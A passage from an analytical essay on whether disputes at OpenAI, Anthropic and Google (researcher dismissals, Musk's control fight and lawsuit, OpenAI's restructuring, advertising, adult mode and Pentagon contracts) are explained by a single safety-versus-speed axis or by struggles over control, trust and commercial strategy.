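OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, which it confirmed on 1 October 2026, is better evidence for the axis. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead a programme that assembled the evidence for a system's safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that the company accused them of handling sensitive information outside its procedures. On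 9 October, OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Each researcher describes a different charge. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had invited METR to examine the attack, and Korbak was the technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

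Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak and Wang for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang says OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. The three's published letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. They say she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he did this with the knowledge of senior people and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

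Three separate charges in one week might suggest that the real reason was something else the researchers had in common, which could be their safety work or their reported use of disappearing messages. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) cites twenty House Democrats for a reported check of the researchers' personal phones. OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Many people who value privacy use this setting, and the researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. But an employer can't check what someone shared in messages that have disappeared, so using the setting could make a company distrust people without proving that they leaked anything.

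The researchers also deny being the source for an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo, but OpenAI had never put the allegation to them. If so, the company gave them no chance to answer a charge that was circulating among their former colleagues.

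American law may not help them much. According to Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, cited in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not those who disclose information to private outsiders or the press. Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't protect those disclosures. He withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were right because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom. An employee can be disloyal without breaking the law, and even a lawful dismissal can discourage people from warning about a danger.

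Balesni, like Aschenbrenner, shared material with people outside OpenAI after removing what he considered sensitive, and thought this was consistent with his job. OpenAI accused both of breaking its rules on information. An employer would understandably want to decide for itself what is sensitive, particularly when the information may concern how its systems work. But safety researchers also have many colleagues at nonprofits and rival companies. A person can be loyal to those colleagues and to OpenAI's stated mission without being as loyal to the company as it expects.

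Korbak, Wang and Balesni closed their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the line that many employees had posted during the 2023 campaign to bring Altman back. The line helped that campaign succeed, and the three researchers reused it to ask former colleagues to hold the company to its mission.

### What pace adds to the October dismissals

The safety-speed axis fits the three researchers' earlier views well. Wang had written about the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself, and Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. In their letter, the three ask for precautions, including permanent outside evaluators and a refusal to develop models that are harder to monitor. The axis also fits a clash over pace that the House Democrats described from the months before the attack. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives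 about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests, and that the executives had replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

These views were common at OpenAI, however. By the researchers' count, 394 of its employees had signed the July petition, which the company itself had endorsed, so concern about pace does not set these three apart. Work with outside evaluators distinguishes them better, but it fits two explanations. A company hostile to scrutiny would look for people to remove among those who do this work, and those employees also have the most chances to share too much.

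OpenAI had tolerated open criticism shortly before. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Three weeks later he no longer worked there. If OpenAI wanted to silence cautious employees, it is a little odd that it tolerated their public posts but acted over private communications. It may have changed its mind after a month of bad publicity, or it may have worried more about private contact with evaluators, who could learn things the public posts did not reveal.

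On paper, the two sides also agreed on much of what the researchers wanted. Altman had publicly promised evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Jakub Pachocki, whose public statements the letter quotes with approval, wanted to prevent a race into designs that nobody could monitor. By the end of October, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models, according to the House Democrats. OpenAI may not keep to all this under pressure, but agreeing on precautions did not prevent the break over who could talk to outsiders and how.

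A fair comparison would be an employee near the fast end of the axis who did the same things. If OpenAI kept a product manager who had used disappearing messages with an investor, the case that it punished the three for caution would be much stronger. If it dismissed the product manager too, loyalty would explain more and pace less. Zoph is an imperfect comparison because the secrets he allegedly shared belonged to another company. OpenAI rejected his former employer's concerns and hired him. Simo may have had good grounds for rejecting them, but the hire suggests that a company's tolerance for an alleged breach of trust depends partly on whether the breach was against itself or another company.

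## Who controls the organization

OpenAI's leaders could decide for themselves what counted as a breach of trust because they controlled the company. Control here means the legal and practical power to appoint an organization's leaders and set its direction, not technical control of AI systems. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means wrote in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that control belongs to whoever can actually choose a majority of the board. They distinguished control from ownership because the thousands of small shareholders in a large American company owned it without running it. Practical power can matter as much as legal power. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had the legal right to replace Altman, but the staff undid their decision by threatening to leave.

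People can accept a process as fair and still fight over who holds power under it. On 13 September 2017, a week before talks about OpenAI's future board and shares collapsed, Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that he was "really impressed with the quality of discussion". In the same email, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company".

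Founders also hold on to control in companies whose products few people fear. The business scholar Noam Wasserman studied 6,130 American startups and found that investors valued a company roughly 17% to 22% less for each of two positions its founder kept, control of the board and the job of chief executive. Part of the gap may exist because stronger startups can recruit outside managers more easily. But it also fits a familiar pattern in which founders accept less wealth to stay in charge. So fear of AI isn't needed to explain a struggle for control at an AI company, although it may make the struggle worse.

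### Musk's terms

In the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders mostly agreed about speed. In July Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that the lab should grow from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Musk had asked for "a high sense of urgency" the year before, and in June 2017 he wanted to find the least expensive way to ensure computing power was no constraint. This would cost far more than the founders expected to raise as a charity. By September they were negotiating over a for-profit company but could not agree on who would run it.

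Musk wanted most of the shares. Shivon Zilis, then the go-between, texted Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50% to 60%. Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk's first figure had been 90%, and that Musk's main argument was that he was the best known of the founders, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk told the jury he thought his share should reflect that he was OpenAI's biggest financial backer.

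Musk planned to appoint four of the seven initial directors, with the other three founders holding the remaining seats. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members. At 16, his four seats would give him what he called a 25% influence, the least he was comfortable with. But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's appointees could have blocked the additions that were supposed to end his majority.

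Musk described himself in that email as "super tired", so an oversight is possible, but Altman's testimony makes it less likely. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports him saying that Musk wanted control only in the early days but would not commit to that in a contract. Altman also said that when Musk's co-founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk answered that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit at the time, and OpenAI chose which emails to publish for the same reason. But Musk's own words in 2017 support the claim that he insisted on control at the start.

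On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated the job. He was afraid that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. They shared that fear, and for the same reason they did not want a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also wrote that they could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

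Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. His complaint was partly about trust, and he testified in 2026 that he had begun to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during these negotiations.

Sutskever and Brockman did not ask Musk to slow down, although a defender of the one-axis reading can fairly point out that their worry about dangerous technology in the wrong hands sounds like caution. Musk was at least as frightened of AI as they were. According to Time (2026), he had co-founded OpenAI out of concern that Google would develop powerful AI and that other billionaires would control it. The letter's main objection was to his having absolute control, so it would still have applied if he had offered to build AGI slowly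 and carefully while keeping that control.

### Tesla and the departure

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The only ways forward he could think of were major expansions of OpenAI and of Tesla's AI work. A day later he forwarded advice from Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead Tesla's AI work, that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk agreed that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google, though he thought even Tesla's chance was small. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected to a smaller deal through Tesla because Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission. According to OpenAI, its staff also did not want to work at Tesla.

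Brockman's reply to Musk that January contains some of the affair's best evidence for the one-axis reading. He wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI must not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", while Musk wanted "immediate and dramatic action" to catch Google. But in the same email Brockman proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. Because he wanted both more work on safety and rapid growth, it is hard to tell from this exchange whether he or Musk was nearer the fast end of the axis.

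Musk left in February 2018. OpenAI told the public that his departure would avoid a future conflict of interest with Tesla. That may have been true, but it left out the failed negotiations. Ten months later he told OpenAI's leaders that unless it changed dramatically, its chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that they should raise billions a year immediately or forget it. He seems to have left because he could not have control and expected OpenAI to lose the race, not because he wanted more caution.

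Altman gave the jury another reason why some staff were glad to see Musk go. According to *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026), he testified that Musk had done "huge damage to the culture" by ranking engineers and scientists, because researchers need long periods to pursue an idea without fear of being fired after a few weak months. He said the departure boosted morale among employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach. The disagreement was in a sense about speed, since Musk wanted quick results, but Altman complained that the pressure made research worse, not more dangerous. He also said that people worried about funding without Musk and wondered whether he would take revenge, so morale can't have improved for everyone.

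### The lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of turning a charity into a source of private profit. He testified that he had supported a for-profit arm but objected when it overshadowed the nonprofit's mission, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). By the trial, he wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, the conversion undone, and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) complained that in January he had asked only for more than $100 billion from the nonprofit for himself, and that he had replaced this demand just before the trial. OpenAI had reason to make the change look bad, but if its description is right, Musk's claim shifted from money to who should run the company.

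On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that this period had run out long before he sued, since his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. According to Daily Journal, Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits.

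The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so the verdict does not establish that the conversion was proper or confirm Altman's testimony that Musk acted out of jealousy. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because a precedent "to loot charities" would damage charitable giving (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). A week after the verdict, his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case, on antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date the deadline passed is a question of fact, and she thought substantial evidence supported the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026). By 9 June OpenAI, now worth $852 billion, had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (Fortune,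 2026).

### The split that produced Anthropic

Anthropic is the clearest example for people who favour the one-axis reading. They say cautious people left a company that was rushing and founded a safer one. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, vice president of safety and policy, left around the same time with several colleagues, and they announced Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei had been writing about the dangers of AI for years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), on which he was a lead author, set out practical research questions about how AI systems could go wrong. His earlier writing gives the one-axis reading some initial support on the prior-views test.

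The safety-versus-speed axis explains the others' choices less well. Tom Brown was the first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had helped show how predictably such models improve with more data and computing power. The three had done as much as almost anyone to speed up the field, yet they all left to found Anthropic. Jan Leike joined OpenAI in January 2021 to lead its alignment research. Paul Christiano, who had done that work before him, left the same month and founded a small nonprofit research group instead of joining the Amodeis. Leike may have accepted his job before he knew about the split. Even so, if caution alone had determined who joined Anthropic, Leike and Christiano would have been more likely to join than Brown.

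Dario Amodei has given first-hand accounts of why he and Anthropic's other founders left OpenAI. He told Fortune in 2023 that they had believed more strongly than most people there that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scale alone would not give them good values. He added that the members of the group trusted one another and wanted to work together. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he denied that they had left over the Microsoft deal or because they opposed commercial products, noting that he had helped to commercialize GPT-3. He said the disagreement was over how to do these things, and that it was "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy people with sincere motives.

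Amodei said all this after Anthropic had become OpenAI's rival, so he had a reason to make Anthropic's founding look principled. He could have done that by talking only about safety, but he also talked about trust and about having a vision of his own, neither of which has an obvious place on a scale from caution to speed.

Sutskever's deposition suggests a struggle for power. According to the passages Mowshowitz reproduces, Sutskever's memo to the directors had a section headed "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". In it, he complained that Altman had not taken a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions.

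Sutskever's account is first-hand evidence of his grievance against Altman, but only second-hand evidence of what Dario Amodei wanted. Sutskever also had a stake in the matter, because anyone who ran all of OpenAI's research would have had authority over him as chief scientist. The memo's claim that Altman set Daniela Amodei against Murati is weaker still, since Sutskever had heard it from Murati. Yet his account of the conditions fits quite well with what Dario Amodei said in public. Someone who wants to pursue his own vision might first ask to run research and, if he gets no clear answer, start a company that he runs himself.

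Reporting on the Microsoft deal seems to contradict Amodei. In 2021 the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the split, who said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Readers can't tell who those people were or whether they took part. The contradiction may also be smaller than it looks, because someone can accept a deal with Microsoft but object to how Altman handled it. Hao reports that some of Amodei's team thought Microsoft had obtained more than Altman had told them. If that was their complaint, they objected to Altman's lack of candour and to having too little say over the company's largest commitment.

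If Anthropic's founders had only wanted more caution, they could have set up something like Christiano's group, which trained no frontier models. A wish for control explains why they built a full competitor with themselves in charge, but not why they held back an early version of Claude or limited their own power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its leaders later created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can in time choose most of its directors. People who wanted power for its own sake would be unlikely to design a body that could outvote them. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without its consent.

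The best explanation for Anthropic's founding is that its founders wanted to build very large models, wanted more care taken over them, and did not trust OpenAI's leaders to direct the work. The one-axis reading correctly identifies the desire for more care. In a 2023 statement of the company's views, Anthropic's leaders argued that useful safety research needed frontier models, and defenders of the one-axis reading can therefore describe building them as a form of caution. But if building these models was both the cautious and the ambitious choice, the decision to found Anthropic is poor evidence of where its founders stood between caution and speed.

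### OpenAI's conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would own shares and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care and education, but would no longer control the business. OpenAI wanted the change largely so that it could raise money. SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, was leading an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

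In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Adler, Campbell and Markov, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit supporting his objection to the plan. They argued that the nonprofit's control was central to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit people like them. They also warned that a company answering to shareholders would be tempted to cut corners on safety. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The former employees thought a company answering to shareholders would have little reason to keep that promise.

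That promise is about as direct a commitment on pace as any AI company has made, so the safety-versus-speed axis explains this brief well. It may also explain why Rosie Campbell, who had signed the 2023 staff letter because she feared everyone would end up at Microsoft, later opposed Altman's plan. She may have been defending the nonprofit's authority over the business both times.

Other opponents of the conversion had little in common with the former employees. Meta asked California's attorney general to stop it, arguing that investors should not get a charity's advantages first and a business's profits later. Meta was giving away its AI models and trying to catch up with OpenAI, so it was far from the cautious end of the axis. A coalition of California charities and community groups wanted the full value of the nonprofit's assets to go to the public. Musk, who was expanding xAI as fast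 as he could, offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI in early 2025.

No single threshold on the safety-speed axis separates all these people from Altman, because Kokotajlo was more cautious than Altman, while Meta and Musk were at least as eager to press ahead. Defenders of the one-axis reading might answer that it concerns disputes inside AI organizations, and that Meta and the charities were outsiders. That restriction is fair and helps their case, since the known opponents who had once worked at OpenAI or sat on its board are mostly cautious, with Musk as the conspicuous exception. Meta and Musk could also gain commercially by holding back a competitor, whether or not they cared about nonprofit control itself. Still, the coalition shows that people who disagreed about pace could agree, for very different reasons, about who should not get control of OpenAI.

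The attorneys general of California and Delaware had power over the outcome because they oversee charities. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025) reports that Altman told employees the decision followed talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. He conceded that raising money might be easier for a "fully normal company" but said OpenAI did not want to be one. The company would still remove its cap on investors' profits.

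Both attorneys general won conditions and did not oppose the conversion, which OpenAI completed that October. On questions of safety and security, directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, did not sit on the board of the business. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

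The conditions settle who may decide and what they may consider. None limits how fast OpenAI can train models or requires it to wait for anyone. People who wanted the nonprofit to keep the power to appoint and dismiss directors got most of what they had asked for, while those who wanted a slower OpenAI got very little except a committee that might one day say no. In February 2026, OpenAI and Musk were still arguing over whether jurors should hear that the attorneys general had approved the conversion (Koenig, 2026, *Musk, OpenAI Spar Over AG OKs, Altman Firing, AI Safety*).

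### Control for the sake of safety

Defenders of the one-axis reading have a good reply to all three cases. People who believe that AI could be catastrophic have an obvious reason to want control over it, especially if they distrust whoever would otherwise have it. On this reading, they want control only as a means to safety. OpenAI's founders linked control to safety from the beginning. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", so whoever controlled the board would be able to block such a release.

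The reply is probably right about many people's motives. Musk feared Google, Sutskever and Brockman feared that Musk would become all-powerful, and the former employees feared what shareholders would demand. But the strong claim is that a person's place on the safety-versus-speed scale predicts which side they take, and a fear shared by people on opposing sides can't predict which side each person will take.

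Two equally cautious founders can still fight over control if each trusts his own judgment more than the other's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if he runs the company and 15% if the other does. Each then believes he can reduce the risk by five percentage points by winning. If their fears double, the figures become 20% and 30%, and the difference grows to ten points. Greater fear makes the struggle more bitter, but they are on opposite sides because of whom they trust. Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2017, when Elon Musk disputed control with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, although all three wanted to prevent an AGI dictatorship.

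The safety-versus-speed axis would explain who sided with whom if people distrusted their opponents for moving too fast. The former employees' warning about cut corners fits that explanation, but the 2017 letter does not, since Sutskever and Brockman were as eager for hardware as Musk was. Amodei's remarks about trustworthy leaders could mean either that Altman was moving too fast or that he was dishonest with people, and the complaint about Microsoft's access makes the second more likely.

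People who want control only to keep AI safe should be willing to trade it for another way of doing so. Sutskever and Brockman do fairly well by this standard. They told Musk that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable" to work with him, though they also admitted that they had let hopes of making money within two or three years drive their decisions. Anthropic's founders gave some of their power to a trust. Musk does worse if Altman's testimony is accurate, because someone who really meant to give up control after a few years would have lost little by committing to that in a contract. Musk could reasonably answer that a contract would have bound him even if his partners turned out to be reckless, but he could give the same answer whenever anyone asked him to give up control.

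By the 2026 trial, both sides said they wanted control, or money, for the sake of safety. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described the central question as whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Altman argued that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to build safe and powerful AI.

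People's actions outside the courtroom are better evidence than either man's testimony. In March 2023 Musk signed a public letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to OpenAI's timeline, he started xAI the same month. This put him at both ends of the safety-speed axis. He may have sincerely wanted everyone to stop but prepared for the likelihood that they would not, or he may have wanted OpenAI to stop while he caught up. In either case he wanted a powerful AI company that he controlled, as he had in 2017.

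## Commercial strategy: what to sell and to whom

An AI company's commercial strategy is its choice of which products to sell, to whom, and on what terms. These choices are separate from speed, because a company can accept or refuse advertising or military customers while developing AI at the same pace. In February 2026 OpenAI was putting advertisements into ChatGPT, while Anthropic was running Super Bowl commercials to announce that Claude would have none. Both companies were releasing products quickly. According to Tech Brew, OpenAI had shipped more than 20 model updates in a year, and Anthropic had released five major models, a coding agent and an agent for everyday tasks.

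Turning customers away can even be a way to compete in the AI race. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He presented this as a defence of America's lead in AI.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on Monday 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how OpenAI built and priced its models. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) quotes. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, since models are expensive to run and ads bring in revenue. But people had told ChatGPT about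 their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda". She feared that advertisers could use this information to manipulate people in ways nobody yet understands or can prevent.

OpenAI had promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell users' data to them, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous*. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow the rules but doubted that later ones would, because OpenAI was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She compared OpenAI to Facebook, which early on told users that they would control their data and vote on its policies.

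Altman's change of mind gives some support to her doubts. In 2024 he called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling". *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, connects the reversal to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. Altman defends the advertisements by saying they fund access for people who can't afford a subscription. Hitzig shared that aim but thought OpenAI could achieve it in other ways. It could use profits from one group of customers to subsidize another, accept independent oversight with real power over users' data, or put the data in a trust with a legal duty to its users.

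None of Hitzig's proposals would slow OpenAI down. Money from business customers would pay for the same chips as money from advertisers, so it is hard to read her resignation as a disguised protest against the AI race. Her complaint is closer to the one OpenAI's directors made in 2023, because both were about trust. But the directors doubted what Altman had told them about past events, while Hitzig doubted that OpenAI would keep its promises given its need for revenue.

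### Adult content and a disputed dismissal

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026, though the news came out only in the week Hitzig left. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, she told The Wall Street Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". Before she was fired, she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content, and Tech Brew reports that she had also raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

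The public evidence doesn't show whose account is right, so her case is poor evidence about what OpenAI punishes. Her case does point to a disagreement over adult mode that other people have described in more detail.

Altman announced ChatGPT's erotic feature in October 2025 as a way to "treat adult users like adults". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the people who turned against it had very different reasons. Engineers found that training on sexual material also led models to describe illegal acts, and that these descriptions were hard to filter out. OpenAI's advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments. Some employees could not see how the feature served the company's mission, and some investors thought it would endanger OpenAI's reputation for little profit. The age-prediction software was wrong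 about one time in ten. OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely in March 2026.

The investors wanted OpenAI to concentrate on combining ChatGPT with coding assistants, not to slow AI development. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the company agreed to drop what it called "side quests". OpenAI said it would move resources to robotics and autonomous software agents. Agents that write software are much closer than erotic chatbots to the automated AI research that worried the signers of the July 2026 petition. So dropping the chatbot, though a win for caution, may have slightly sped up the work that frightened those signers more.

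### A letter that gives no single cause

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, also left on 9 February. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reproduces his letter to colleagues, which said the world was in peril, "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from many connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, whether in himself, in society or at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not say what those pressures were. He also praised his colleagues' integrity, wrote that he had achieved what he wanted to at the company, and hoped to study poetry.

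Sharma named no product, customer or launch date when he mentioned pressures. They could have been pressures to release models sooner, to earn more money, or to do more work than a small team could manage. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* put his departure under a headline about danger, but someone else could quote the same line as a protest against commerce. A researcher who counts departures by cause should leave his cause blank, because any other entry would mostly reflect the researcher's expectations.

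Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, left in the same month with much less attention. He joined OpenAI as head of preparedness, which involves getting ready for dangerous capabilities. He wrote that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was not much time. His move was the reverse of Leike's in 2024 and contrary to what the safety-speed axis predicts. Scandinaro may have thought he could prevent more harm at OpenAI.

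### Research a company may not want to publish

Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI the previous September over what its economic research team could publish. WIRED reported that he had struggled to publish high-quality research there, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Four unnamed people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. Cunningham declined to comment.

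OpenAI denies suppressing research. A spokesman said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist the year before, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that he did not want to avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that OpenAI was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", which people expect to take responsibility for outcomes. His argument could support publishing bad news, because people affected by a technology need to know about it, or holding the news back until the company has a remedy. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a programme for outside economists to study AI's effects (OpenAI, 2026). This counts somewhat in its favour, although the company selects the participants.

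A company selling AI has a commercial interest in what people believe about AI's effect on jobs, since a frightening study could put off the public and encourage regulation. But a company can also benefit from bad news. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, and David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to shape regulation to its advantage. Sacks had his own political reasons for the accusation, but a company's willingness to publish alarming findings is still not a good measure of how much it wants to slow down.

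Cunningham now studies AI capabilities at METR, including how AI might improve itself. This doesn't establish that he was cautious all along, as the one-axis reading would suggest, because he moved after the dispute and an economist who mainly wanted freedom to publish might have done the same. According to the reports, he wanted independent research at OpenAI, which the company could have given him without delaying any models.

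### Google and Project Maven

Military customers are the hardest example because weapons can kill people, so an objection to them sounds like an objection about safety. The best-known early protest was at Google in 2018, over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition stating that Google "should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

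The employees asked Google to refuse a customer, not to do less AI research. An engineer who wanted to build better image recognition as quickly as possible could have signed without contradiction. Google removed the promise from its public website in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was more willing to sell to the Pentagon than its reputation for caution might suggest. It was the first frontier lab to put models on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In January 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept.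 Amodei refused on 26 February.

In his statement, he supported military AI in general but rejected two uses for different reasons. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where the law permits it. His example was that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He rejected fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, because he thought today's AI was not reliable enough to run them and the necessary oversight did not exist. He thought such weapons might still prove critical to national defence, and he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable.

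Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in either use, according to DW. He called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, but Amodei was worried about kinds that were still legal. If both men meant what they wrote, much of the dispute was about who should set the limits.

In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two legal designations. A judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other two to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

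### OpenAI signs

On 27 February, a day after Anthropic's refusal, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The contract allowed "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said that it would not permit mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI argued that its protections were more effective than any Anthropic had had. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters, and involve its engineers and safety researchers. OpenAI had been slower than Anthropic to take on classified work for the Pentagon because, it said, its safeguards hadn't been ready.

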